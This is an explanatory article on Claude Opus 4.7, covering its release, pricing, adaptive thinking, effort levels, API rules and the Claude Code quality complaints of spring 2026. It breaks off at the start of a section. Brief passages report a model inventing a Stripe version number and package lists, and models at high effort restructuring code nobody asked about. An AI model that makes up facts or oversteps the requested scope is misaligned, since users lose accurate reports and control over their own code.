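# New features in Claude Opus 4.7: extra-high effort, adaptive thinking, file-based memory, higher-resolution vision and self-checking

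## What Claude Opus 4.7 is and what changed at its release

Claude Opus 4.7 is a large language model, a program that produces text and computer code in response to a user's input. The American company Anthropic released it on 16 April 2026, ten weeks after Opus 4.6. Anthropic sells its Claude models in several sizes. Haiku is small and cheap, Sonnet is in the middle, and Opus was then the most capable line on general sale.

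On the day of release, Anthropic offered the model in all its Claude products, to outside developers, and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic's *Release notes* confirm the date, though Google Cloud lists 15 April for its platform.

Claude Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A token is the unit of text or image that a model reads or writes, often a word or part of one. The rates date from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (November 2025), but Opus 4.7 divides text into tokens differently, so the same document can cost more at the same rates.

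### Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced a week before the release but did not sell to the public. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, it had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers don't know about. Anthropic therefore limited access to a group of partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the Opus price.

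As part of that plan, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training, and it released the model with filters that detect and block high-risk cybersecurity requests. The company wanted to see how the filters worked in ordinary use before applying them to a model as strong as Mythos. Anthropic's own comparison chart showed Opus 4.7 behind Mythos, and Axios put the gap in its headline, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*.

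Opus 4.7 seems to be a clear improvement on Opus 4.6 for programming but only a modest one overall. It scored 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with coding, visual reasoning improvements* (2026) put at nearly 10% above its predecessor. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists the model's score on that index as 157, compared with 156 for Opus 4.6 and 160 for an OpenAI model from March 2026. Opus 4.7 ranked third among the 176 models Epoch AI tracked at the time.

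### One coding task, and the terms it needs

Suppose a developer maintains a program that reads dates from invoices and crashes on 29 February. She opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asks it to find and fix the bug.

Claude Code is ordinary software on her computer, separate from the model. It gathers her request, some standing instructions (the "system prompt") and a list of available actions, and sends them to Opus 4.7 through the Messages API, the interface through which programs send requests to Claude. It also sends settings, including effort, which controls how much work the model puts into a response. If she wrote her own program to call the same interface directly, Claude Code's default settings would not apply. For Opus 4.7, the default effort is extra-high in Claude Code but high on the Messages API.

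The model cannot open her files directly, so it first replies with a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do something. Here, it requests the file that contains the date code. Claude Code reads the file and sends back the contents. The model then makes one tool call to edit the code and another to run the program's tests. Two tests fail. The model reads the error messages, thinks (writes reasoning tokens before or between the parts of its visible answer), and makes further tool calls to change a second line and rerun the tests. This time they pass, and the model writes a short summary for the developer. An agentic run is a chain like this one, in which the model repeatedly acts through tool calls, reads the results and decides what to do next.

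Each step in the chain is a new request that carries the conversation so far, including the instructions, the file, the test output and normally the model's earlier reasoning. All of this must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Opus 4.7* lists a context window of 1 million tokens and a maximum of 128,000 tokens for a single response.

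The repetition also explains why long runs cost money even when the model writes little. If the invoice repair takes ten requests averaging 30,000 input tokens each, and the model writes 12,000 tokens in total, the input costs $1.50 at list price and the output costs 30 cents. The real bill would be lower, since Anthropic charges only 50 cents per million tokens for input still cached from an earlier request. For Claude Code subscribers, token use mostly affects how soon they reach their usage limits.

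When the developer ends the conversation, the model keeps nothing from it. If she starts a new session the next morning, the model has no record that the leap-year fault was in two places unless someone wrote that in a file. The model can write the file itself through a tool call.

### What changed, and what kind of change each was

Anthropic's list of what is new in Opus 4.7 includes three kinds of change. New settings are optional for developers. Changes to the interface's rules apply to every request and can break older programs. Improvements in trained behaviour can't be switched on or off, and users can only find out how large they are by measuring them.

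| Kind | Feature | Before | With Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New setting | Extra-high effort (xhigh) | Four levels: low, medium, high, max | A fifth level, between high and max |
| New setting | Task budget (public beta) | Not offered | An advisory token total for a whole agentic run |
| Changed rule | Thinking | Adaptive, or a fixed token allowance | Adaptive only: the model decides whether and how much to think |
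| Changed rule | Image size | Less than a third as many pixels | Up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge, about 3.75 megapixels |
| Trained behaviour | Notes in files | Possible | Better use of them, according to Anthropic |
| Trained behaviour | Self-verification | Present to some degree | More of it, according to Anthropic |

The last two rows describe improvements to existing abilities. Any model that can read and write files through tool calls can store notes in them, so this was possible before April 2026. Anthropic claimed only that Opus 4.7 is "better at using" such files across long, multi-session work. Anthropic had also credited Opus 4.6, launched in February, with review and debugging skills that helped it catch its own mistakes, so Axios overstated the change when it wrote of "a new ability" to double-check work.

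Adaptive thinking also predates Opus 4.7. It arrived with Opus 4.6 as an alternative to the fixed thinking allowance. Opus 4.7 removed the fixed allowance, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), published on release day.

A smaller rule change also affected some developers. Earlier models accepted three sampling parameters (temperature, top_p and top_k), which control how randomly the model chooses each token. On Opus 4.7, the Messages API returns an error for any non-default value. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the parameters instead.

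Some of the model's behaviour also changed by default. Opus 4.7 takes instructions more literally than Opus 4.6, so a prompt that relied on the older model to skip an instruction or interpret it loosely can give odd results. According to Anthropic's guide, the new model also calls tools less often, reasons more, and delegates fewer parts of a task to subagents (helper instances of the model). Programs tuned closely to Opus 4.6 needed some retuning.

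### The complaints about Opus 4.6

For weeks before Opus 4.7 was released, users had complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse. Some suspected that Anthropic had weakened it on purpose, to save money or to free computing power for Mythos. Axios reported the suspicion and Anthropic's denial that it had made any change to move computing resources to other projects.

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis she published on GitHub. She found that between late February and early March, Claude had stopped reading widely before changing code and had begun editing almost at once. It also made more mistakes, stopped too early and needed more correction. She linked these changes to shallower thinking. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied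 that she was probably misreading part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning but had not reduced it. But he confirmed that the company had lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium in early March, and said that users had asked for lower token consumption.

A week after the release of Opus 4.7, on 23 April, the company gave a fuller explanation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in its products:

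- On 4 March it lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because on high the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The deletion should have happened once per session. Through a programming error it happened again at every later turn, so that the model went on working with less and less record of why it had done what it did. Anthropic fixed the error on 10 April.
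- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. In later tests one evaluation fell by 3%, for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 alike, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic said that programs calling the Messages API directly were unaffected. The developer Simon Willison accepted this account. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026), a note with the same title as Anthropic's, he concluded that the complaints were based on real problems and that the software around the models was at fault.

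The explanation is plausible and specific, but it is Anthropic's own and does not cover everything. Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to late February, before the first of the three changes. A Microsoft researcher whom Nolan quotes found the tool sloppy even with effort set to max. The lower default cannot explain that, although the deletion error might. The critics were also partly right about intent. Anthropic did not weaken the model, but it knowingly chose a slightly less capable default, and most users never changed it.

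The third change matters most for Opus 4.7. It took effect on release day, so people who tried the new model in Claude Code during its first four days used it with an instruction that made it worse at coding. Judgments of the model from those days are therefore somewhat less reliable.

Anthropic added the instruction because it found Opus 4.7 wordy. In its April explanation, it called the model "quite verbose" compared with its predecessor. But in its release-day guide, it had described Opus 4.7 as less verbose by default than Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not explain the discrepancy, though the guide may have referred to the length of answers and the April post to all the tokens a run produces.

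### Successors and present status

Opus 4.7 was the newest Opus for six weeks. The models that followed it in 2026 were:

- **28 May: Opus 4.8**, at the same price. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) noted that it still trailed Mythos.
- **9 June: Fable 5**, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as the first model of the Mythos class for general use. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to those who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June and began to restore it on 1 July.
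- **24 July: Opus 5**, a date that Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, confirms. Anthropic put it close to Fable 5 in ability, at half the price.
- **22 September: Opus 5.5**, the current Opus in early December 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) estimates that it costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. Its list price is $4 and $20 per million tokens, so it is also cheaper per token than Opus 4.7.

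Opus 4.7 remains in service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as active, with retirement no sooner than 16 April 2027. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires any public model, but Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of the service set their own retirement dates. The model's reference page labels Opus 4.7 "legacy", which means it will get no more updates and might be deprecated later, and advises users to move to a newer Opus. Anthropic deprecated Mythos Preview, the stronger model from April, on 9 June, the day that model's successor came out.

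## Adaptive thinking as the only thinking mode

A language model produces one token at a time and can't change earlier ones, so a model that starts answering immediately has to get everything right the first time. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes how a model that thinks first restates the question, tries an approach, checks intermediate results and abandons whatever turns out to be wrong. It then writes the answer with all of that work in its context.

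In Anthropic's sample request, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model does three divisions with remainders in its thinking and gets 21, then explains the method in the visible answer.

Anthropic bills thinking at the output rate, whether or not the developer sees the text, so how much the model thinks affects the developer's bill. In a sample response in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens were thinking. Before Opus 4.6, developers controlled the amount of thinking by setting a number. With Opus 4.7, they can only switch thinking on or off and give the model general guidance on how much to think.

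### The manual thinking budget

In the older mode, a developer added a `thinking` field to the request, with its type set to `enabled` and a token allowance called `budget_tokens`. The model then always thought before responding. The allowance had to be at least 1,024 tokens and normally less than `max_tokens`, the limit on the whole response. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* suggests starting near the minimum for simple tasks and at 16,000 tokens or more for complex ones. Above 32,000, it recommends batch processing, because such long requests can hit network timeouts.

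The budget gave less control than it appeared to. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* defined it as the most the model was allowed to use, but the company now calls it a target, not a strict cap. The model could also stop well short of the budget. Anthropic charges only for the tokens a model generates, so if a question took 300 tokens of a 10,000-token budget, the user didn't pay for the rest.

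Manual budgets also worked poorly for agents. Opus 4.5 needed an extra header to think between tool calls, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking. Opus 4.6 couldn't do this in manual mode, so it thought once at the start and then worked through its tool calls without reasoning about the results.

### How adaptive thinking works

In adaptive mode, which arrived with Opus 4.6, the developer sets the type to `adaptive` and doesn't specify an amount of thinking. On each request, the model judges how complex the input is and decides whether to think and for how long. If it decides not to, the response contains no thinking. The effort setting makes the model more or less likely to think but doesn't fix how much it thinks.

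The invoice program that crashes on 29 February shows how this can play out. Suppose the developer's own software calls the Messages API with adaptive thinking on:

1. The first request contains the bug report and the list of tools. The model thinks. A crash on that one date suggests code that moves a date to another year without checking for leap years, and the likeliest place is the file that handles dates. It makes a tool call to read that file.
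2. The file comes back, and the faulty line is where the model expected it. There is nothing to work out, so the model skips thinking and goes straight to a tool call that edits the line.
3. The edit succeeds. The model calls the test program, again without thinking.
4. Two tests fail, both on payment deadlines, which the edited function doesn't calculate. This is a surprise, and the model thinks again. It compares the two failures, works out that a second function makes the same mistake, and makes a tool call to change that one too.
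5. After another test run, everything passes, and the model writes a short summary.

A real run could divide its thinking differently, but this pattern fits Anthropic's description. The model usually does most of its reasoning in the first request after new user input, and it can skip reasoning in requests that only process tool results, even at the two highest effort levels. With a manual budget on Opus 4.6, the model could not have thought about the failed tests when it reached them in step 4.

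Some other settings can turn thinking off without any warning. Anthropic treats the whole sequence above as one turn, and the thinking setting has to stay the same throughout. If a program changes it partway through, the API runs that request without thinking and returns no error. If a developer forces Opus 4.7 to call a tool, the response starts with the tool call, so the model doesn't think first.

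Opus 4.7 seems to distribute its thinking differently from Opus 4.6. Anthropic told Claude Code users that the new model was less prone to overthinking, but warned in the launch announcement that the model thinks more at higher effort levels, particularly on later turns of agentic work. These statements can both be true if the model thinks less on easy steps and more on hard ones, but developers shouldn't expect lower bills.

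Users can also ask for more or less thinking in plain words. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to messages that need more thought, and an instruction to answer directly when they don't. The effect depends on the exact wording, so the company advises developers to test such phrases on a sample of their own traffic. *Adaptive thinking*, Amazon's guide for customers who use Claude through AWS, warns that asking the model to think less may reduce quality on tasks that benefit from reasoning.

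### What "the only mode" means

On the Messages API, Opus 4.7 does no thinking unless the request enables it, and adaptive thinking is the only mode available.

| `thinking` field in the request | What happens on Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|
| None | The model answers without thinking |
| `{"type": "adaptive"}` | The model decides whether and how much to think |
| `{"type": "enabled", "budget_tokens": 10000}` | The API rejects the request with a 400 error |

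A 400 error is the standard web code for an invalid request. The developer also gets a message to use adaptive thinking and the effort setting instead, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*. On Opus 4.7, the `disabled` value has the same result as leaving the field out.

The first row is the dangerous one. A program written for Opus 4.6 with a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens immediately returns an error on Opus 4.7. If the developer removes the error by deleting the whole `thinking` field, the model no longer thinks at all. The program runs faster and costs less, but it may get noticeably worse at hard problems, with no error to explain why. The correct fix is to replace the budget with `adaptive`.

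Developers who use the model through a reseller may not see the error. OpenRouter ignores any token limit they set on this model's reasoning and doesn't warn them.

Leaving thinking off is sometimes reasonable. Håvard Ihle, quoted by the AI blogger thezvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, tested the model on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Without thinking, Opus 4.7 basically matched Opus 4.6 at high effort while using a tenth of the tokens.

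### The Claude app and Claude Code

At launch, the Claude app let users turn "adaptive thinking" off. This turned thinking off completely, but some users assumed it would bring back the older behaviour, in which the model always thought. One user quoted in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* had expected "thinking all the time". In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi called the design terrible and advised readers to leave adaptive thinking on and to use Claude Code for anything that definitely needed thought.

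The "Adaptive" label was misleading because it suggested that switching it off would select another way of thinking, and Opus 4.7 has no other. Anthropic has since changed the wording. The app's current help page, *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, describes a toggle called "Thinking" (or "Extended") and a separate effort menu. Both are available for Opus 4.7 and can be used in any combination. When thinking is on, the app shows a timer and an expandable section with a summary of the reasoning.

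Claude Code uses adaptive thinking with Opus 4.7, so its users get thinking without asking for it. They normally see little of it. Boris Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, said before the release that Claude Code hides thinking because most people don't look at it, and that hiding it saves the time needed to write summaries. Users who want the summaries can turn them back on with the `showThinkingSummaries` setting.

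### Why the thinking text comes back empty

Even developers who turned thinking on after moving to Opus 4.7 were often surprised to find no text in the thinking block, the part of the response reserved for reasoning.

The `display` field controls how the API returns the model's thinking text. Anthropic changed its default from `summarized` on Opus 4.6 to `omitted` on Opus 4.7, which leaves the text out. Anthropic says it did this for speed, because when a program receives a response piece by piece, the server can skip the thinking text and start sending the answer sooner. The model still does the thinking, and Anthropic still charges for it in full.

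This default is sensible for automated programs that never show reasoning to anyone, but worse for chat programs that used to display reasoning as it arrived. Anthropic's *Model Migration Guide* warns that users will see what looks like a long pause before any output, and that nothing in the response indicates a fault. Programs that log the reasoning would record blank entries.

Setting `display` to `summarized` returns a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model. The model that did the thinking doesn't receive the summary. No setting returns the full text. According to Anthropic, summaries keep the benefits of thinking while preventing misuse. In April the company invited customers with a rare need for the full text to contact its sales team. Each response includes the number of thinking tokens, so developers who only want to know how much thinking took place don't need the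 text.

Every thinking block also has a `signature`, a long string that holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. When a program sends the block back, the server decrypts the signature and gives the model the original reasoning, so the program has to return each block unchanged. Each tool result reaches the model in a new request, so in step 4 of the invoice example, the model can build on its earlier conclusions only if the program has returned the thinking from step 1. A block that looks empty still contains the full reasoning, and any text a developer types into the blank field has no effect.

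The API also uses the signature to check that Claude wrote the block. If a program edits, reorders or drops thinking blocks from the latest response while returning a tool result, it gets a 400 error. This usually happens by accident. For example, Anthropic sometimes withholds part of the reasoning for safety reasons and returns it in a block named `redacted_thinking`. A program that keeps only blocks named `thinking` drops these and breaks the sequence.

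Outside tool use, a program may leave out the thinking from earlier turns, but Anthropic recommends sending everything. Opus models from 4.5 onwards keep earlier thinking in the conversation by default, where it takes up space in the context window and is billed as input. The Claude Code fault of 26 March showed the problems that losing this thinking can cause.

### Is it better than a fixed budget?

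The main argument for adaptive thinking is that requests vary in difficulty. A company's support program might receive "What are your opening hours?" and, a minute later, "Why do my last three invoices disagree?" With a manual budget, both questions get the same thinking allowance. A low budget is too small for the invoice question, while a high one delays the answer about opening hours with unnecessary thinking.

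The waste from a fixed thinking budget was smaller than it sounds, since the model could stop early and unused budget cost nothing. Running short on hard problems was a more serious problem, because the developer had to guess how hard a problem would be, whereas with adaptive thinking the model decides how much to think after reading it. For agents, being able to think again after an unexpected result is probably more valuable than fixing either problem.

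In a passage about moving to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's *Model Migration Guide* also states that adaptive thinking outperforms the manual mode on internal evaluations. It gives no scores, and it doesn't name the evaluations or say how large the manual budgets were. The budget size matters a lot, because a budget of 2,000 tokens is much easier to beat than one of 64,000. AWS goes further and writes that adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance", also without data. Amazon sells access to the model, and parts of its guide repeat Anthropic's advice word for word, so its claim is not really independent.

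Outsiders can't check the claim on Opus 4.7, which rejects manual budgets, but they could on Opus 4.6, which accepts both modes. A test on agentic tasks would still be hard to interpret, because manual mode on Opus 4.6 lacks thinking between tool calls. Adaptive thinking might win entirely because of that difference, regardless of whether the model chooses well when to think. A fair test would use single questions of mixed difficulty and compare the two modes at the same average number of thinking tokens.

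Opponents of the change complain that they lost a control they used. The software developer Schmalbach accepts that a high thinking budget didn't solve every problem on Opus 4.6. But for a risky database migration or a subtle fault in a live system, he wants to force the model to think hard, and "not just hope it decides the task deserves it". In his view, users can only request maximum thinking on Opus 4.7.

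Schmalbach is right that no effort level guarantees that the model will think on a given request. AWS's guide says the model always thinks at high effort and above, but Anthropic's current documentation contradicts this. The manual budget guaranteed some thinking before each response, which was its most useful property for his purposes.

Users can also no longer limit thinking alone. `max_tokens` sets a hard cap on thinking and the answer combined, so a model that thinks for too long can leave its answer unfinished. In an agentic run, the cap applies to each request, not to the whole run. Anthropic acknowledges that manual budgets remain useful for work that needs "predictable latency or precise control over thinking costs". Customers with such work have to approximate that control on Opus 4.7 with effort and `max_tokens`, or stay on an older model.

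Anthropic hasn't given a technical reason why a model couldn't support both adaptive thinking and a manual thinking budget. Claude Mythos Preview supports both, with adaptive thinking as the default.

### Reports of too little thinking

The best evidence that adaptive thinking can go wrong comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Code before Opus 4.7. After reading a user's transcripts of five bad sessions, bcherny reported on Hacker News that every request had used high effort, so the lowered default was not to blame. The model had done no thinking in the turns where it invented a version number for the payment service Stripe, part of an identifier for a saved code change, and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct.

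He concluded that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning to some turns, and said his team was investigating. In the meantime, users could set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADAPTIVE_THINKING=1` to go back to a fixed budget. One user replied that this made a huge difference. The user who had sent the transcripts tried it, kept getting poor results, and decided that adaptive thinking wasn't the cause, or at least not the only one.

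Five transcripts from one dissatisfied user are a small sample, and they came from sessions that had gone wrong. Measuring the effect of the missing thinking would also require counting the turns without thinking that went well, which could be most of them in a normal session. Still, the pattern is specific and fits how the feature works. A question about a version number looks easy, so the model may answer from memory when a little thinking would have led it to look the number up.

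Anthropic's explanation of 23 April attributed the complaints about Claude Code to three causes, none of which was adaptive thinking. Perhaps Anthropic found that one of the three, the deletion of old reasoning, had caused the odd turns, or perhaps adaptive thinking was a separate and smaller problem. Anthropic left the question open, which was a poor way to treat customers who had been told to turn the feature off. On Opus 4.7, customers couldn't switch to a fixed thinking budget instead, because the model doesn't accept one.

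Complaints about Opus 4.7 began within a day of its release. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick objected that the model gave worse results on work other than mathematics and code because it classed such work as needing little thought and users could not override this. A Claude product manager replied that Anthropic was exploring fixes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Opus 4.7 Adaptive Thinking Criticism Spurs Fixes* (2026). The app now has an effort menu, which partly addresses the objection by letting users push the model towards more thinking.

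A small experiment by the journalist Kelsey Piper supports Mollick's point about the app. She gives models 1,000 words of her own unpublished fiction and asks who wrote them. According to thezvi, Opus 4.7 was the first model to answer correctly, and it did so five times out of five through the API with thinking at maximum. In the app it was unreliable, and sometimes succeeded only when she pressed it to think more. Both tests used adaptive thinking, the only thinking mode Opus 4.7 has. Her result therefore suggests that the app's settings at the time were too low for the task, but it doesn't show that letting the model decide how much to think is a mistake.

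The largest measured drop is on MRCR, a test of whether the model can retrieve the right passage from several hidden in a very long text. With eight hidden passages, the score fell from 91.9% for Opus 4.6 to 59.2% for Opus 4.7 on texts of 256,000 tokens, and from 78.3% to 32.2% at 1 million tokens. These figures appear in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post on Anthropic's safety and testing report. According to the post, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.6 does much better on this kind of task with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens. Thezvi also thought the older model owed its score to a very large budget of a kind Opus 4.7 doesn't support.

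This may be the clearest example of what customers lost, but it compares two different models as well as two ways of thinking. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 differently and gave it a new tokenizer, and one observer quoted by thezvi thought it was less interested in needle-in-a-haystack searches. Without a score for Opus 4.6 in adaptive mode on the same texts, nobody can tell how much of the drop in score comes from removing the thinking budget. Testing both models before switching would be wise for anyone whose work depends on finding details in very long documents.

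Thezvi blamed most of the weaknesses he saw in Opus 4.7 on how Anthropic had implemented adaptive thinking, and suggested that the company did it that way because it was short of computing power. That is possible, since a model that skips thinking costs less to run. But Anthropic also raised Claude Code's default effort at the same launch, and says the new model thinks more at high effort, so saving on thinking was probably not its main aim.

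### What later models kept

Anthropic did not bring manual budgets back. In later Opus models, it made thinking harder to avoid:

| Model | Thinking if the request doesn't mention it | Manual budget | Can a developer turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Off | Accepted (the only mode) | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | Off | Accepted, but due for removal | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | Off | Error | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Off | Error | Yes |
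| Opus 5 | On (adaptive) | Error | Only at high effort or below |
| Opus 5.5 | On (adaptive) | Error | No |

Opus 5 turns thinking on by default, whereas Opus 4.7 leaves it off. If a program doesn't configure thinking, changing only the model name from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 therefore turns it on and adds charges for it. The program may also need a higher `max_tokens`, because a limit that was generous for an answer may be too small for an answer plus reasoning.

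Anthropic warns that Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call into its visible text when thinking is off. Such a call never runs, and in agentic work the stray text stays in the conversation and affects later turns. Anthropic recommends leaving thinking on and lowering the effort instead.

Adaptive thinking is the only option on Opus 5.5. It is always on, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, although the model can still skip thinking on an easy request. At the same effort level, Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5, and Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium. The thinking text is still empty by default. The rules for sending thinking back to the API are stricter. If a program changes the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message, the thinking that follows the change can become invalid, and the API may reject the request.

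## Effort levels and the new extra-high setting

Opus 4.7 no longer supports manual thinking budgets, so effort is the main control developers have over how much work the model does. The effort level can affect how much the model thinks, how many files it reads, how many times it runs tests, and how long its explanations are.

On the Messages API, developers set the effort level in the `output_config.effort` field, which accepts `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh` or `max`. Claude Code and the Claude app offer the same five levels in a menu.

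### How the setting works

Hallie (2026), who works at Anthropic, explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay the same at every effort level. The model receives the level as input alongside the prompt. Anthropic trained the model to behave differently at each level, particularly in how thorough and certain it is before it treats a task as finished.

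Anthropic's *Effort* calls the effort setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Only `max_tokens` enforces a token limit. At low effort, the model still thinks about a hard enough problem, though less than it would at high effort.

The effort level affects everything the model writes, including its thinking, visible text and tool calls, so it makes a difference even when thinking is off. At lower levels the model makes fewer tool calls, combines several operations into one, skips the introduction and confirms the result in a few words. At higher levels it may explain a plan first, make more calls, comment its code more fully and finish with a detailed summary. Extra tool calls also raise the input bill.

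In one example from Hallie, the same prompt produces about seven times as many tokens at the higher of two effort levels. She doesn't describe the task, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the range.

The effort level seems to affect visible text less than the rest of the output, at least in later models. According to Anthropic, changing the effort on Opus 5 doesn't reliably shorten its answers, and on Fable 5.2 it barely changes their length. Users who want shorter answers from those models can ask for them in the prompt instead.

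### From three levels to five

The effort setting began in November 2025 as a beta feature of Opus 4.5. LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many companies' models, still has an early version of the documentation on its page *Anthropic Effort Parameter*. That version lists only three levels: low, medium and high. High was the default and meant "maximum capability".

Opus 4.6 added a max level above high. The reference page for LangChain, another developer library, lists max as exclusive to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 then added xhigh between high and max, so high, once the top level, is now the middle one.

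Anthropic says it chooses effort levels as points along a curve of performance against compute, to give users a good range of options. Opus 4.7 adds xhigh between high and max. On Opus 4.6, users who wanted more than high had to use max, which can use an excessive number of tokens on long agentic runs.

Older models don't have the xhigh level, and some software substitutes another level without showing an error. Claude Code runs xhigh as high on Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, so anyone who compares Opus 4.6 and 4.7 "at xhigh" is comparing high with xhigh. OpenRouter (2026) makes the same substitution. Until 22 June 2026, it also ignored its own `reasoning.effort` setting on recent Claude models. Customers who used that setting to request xhigh during the first two months of Opus 4.7 got the default level unless they had also set the separate `verbosity` field.

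### Anthropic's advice for Opus 4.7

| Level | Recommended use | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Short, tightly defined tasks | Add a checklist if the task has several parts |
| Medium | Ordinary work where cost matters | Weaker on harder tasks |
| High | Difficult work on a budget, or several sessions at once | The minimum for most work that needs intelligence |
| Xhigh | Coding, agentic work and repeated searching | Uses noticeably more tokens than high |
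| Max | The very hardest problems, or testing the model's limits | Often a large extra cost for a small gain, and some overthinking |

Anthropic's advice on effort levels isn't entirely consistent. It recommends medium for "the average workflow" but high as the minimum for most "intelligence-sensitive" work, and doesn't explain how to tell the two apart. For coding, it suggested starting at high or xhigh in the launch announcement but recommended xhigh in a guide published the same day.

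In a hypothetical example, customers complain that the total in their invoice email is sometimes a cent higher than the total on the attached PDF. Separate files calculate the total for the email, the PDF and a monthly export to the accountant. The email and export files wrongly round every line before adding, but the developer mentions only the email.

- At low effort, the model opens the email file, corrects the rounding and reports the fix in one sentence. It runs no tests, and the export is still wrong.
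- At high effort, it searches the project for other code that adds up invoice lines and finds the same mistake in the export. It corrects both files, runs the existing tests and writes a short summary.
- At xhigh, it also notices that three files do the same calculation. It moves the calculation into one shared function and writes a new test, which fails on refunds because the amounts are negative. It fixes that as well and runs all the tests again.
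- At max, it does all of this and continues. It compares two ways of storing money, looks at currencies without cents and reruns the tests after each experiment. It may discover that invoices in yen are wrong, or it may spend twice as much and deliver the same fix as xhigh.

The low-effort result is incomplete, but the model did what the developer asked. A developer who reviews every change might prefer it to the xhigh result, in which the model restructured code she hadn't mentioned. In Anthropic's tests on two later models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the models checked their work more and covered more edge cases at higher effort, but they also made more choices on their own.

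Hallie's rule for bad results is to raise the effort if the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and to use a stronger model if it had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong.

### Low and medium are stricter than on Opus 4.6

Opus 4.7 follows its effort level more closely than Opus 4.6 did, especially at low and medium. At a low setting, it does only what the user requested, whereas Opus 4.6 often did more.

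Anthropic describes this behaviour without giving a cause. The most likely one is that the model reads instructions more literally and would treat a signal to do less the same way.

A program that worked on Opus 4.6 at medium effort may have relied on extra checks that nobody requested, and those checks can disappear when it moves to Opus 4.7. Anthropic advises raising the effort when reasoning looks shallow, rather than trying to fix it with prompts. If a program must stay at low effort for speed, developers can add a sentence to the prompt explaining that the task needs several steps of reasoning.

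Anthropic also claims that Opus 4.7 at low or medium effort beats Opus 4.6 at the same level, sometimes with fewer tokens, but it published no scores with that claim. One small outside benchmark gives some reason to doubt the claim for medium. DuelLab's *Claude Opus 4.7 is the first Claude with a V-shaped effort curve* compares three settings: none, medium and the highest available. Opus 4.6 rose from 64 points at none to 72 at both medium and highest, whereas Opus 4.7 did worse at medium than at either end. But an OpenAI model and a Google model had the same dip, so it may come from the benchmark rather than from how Anthropic trained Opus 4.7. DuelLab calls its own explanation speculation. The result is mainly a good reason to test medium before relying on it.

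### Different defaults in the API and Claude Code

Opus 4.7 defaults to xhigh effort in Claude Code but to high on the Messages API. A developer who tries a task in Claude Code and then builds it into her own program through the API therefore gets less effort unless she sets xhigh explicitly. Thinking is also off by default on the API, which adds to the difference.

When Opus 4.7 launched, Anthropic moved all existing Claude Code users to xhigh unless they had chosen a level themselves. In descending order of priority, the settings that override this default are the `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL` environment variable, a level chosen during the session, a level given when starting Claude Code and the user's saved settings. Organisations can also cap the level their staff use.

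Some of the details are easy to miss:

- Setting the environment variable to `auto` doesn't restore xhigh. Claude Code then sends no level at all, and Opus 4.7 falls back to the API default of high.
- Max lasts only for the current session, unless the user sets it through the environment variable.
- Typing "ultrathink" in a prompt asks for deeper reasoning on that turn. On some later models it can also raise the turn to xhigh, but on Opus 4.7 it only adds an instruction.

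Benchmark scores may come from an effort level that neither product uses by default. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran Opus 4.7 at max.

### Changing effort during a conversation

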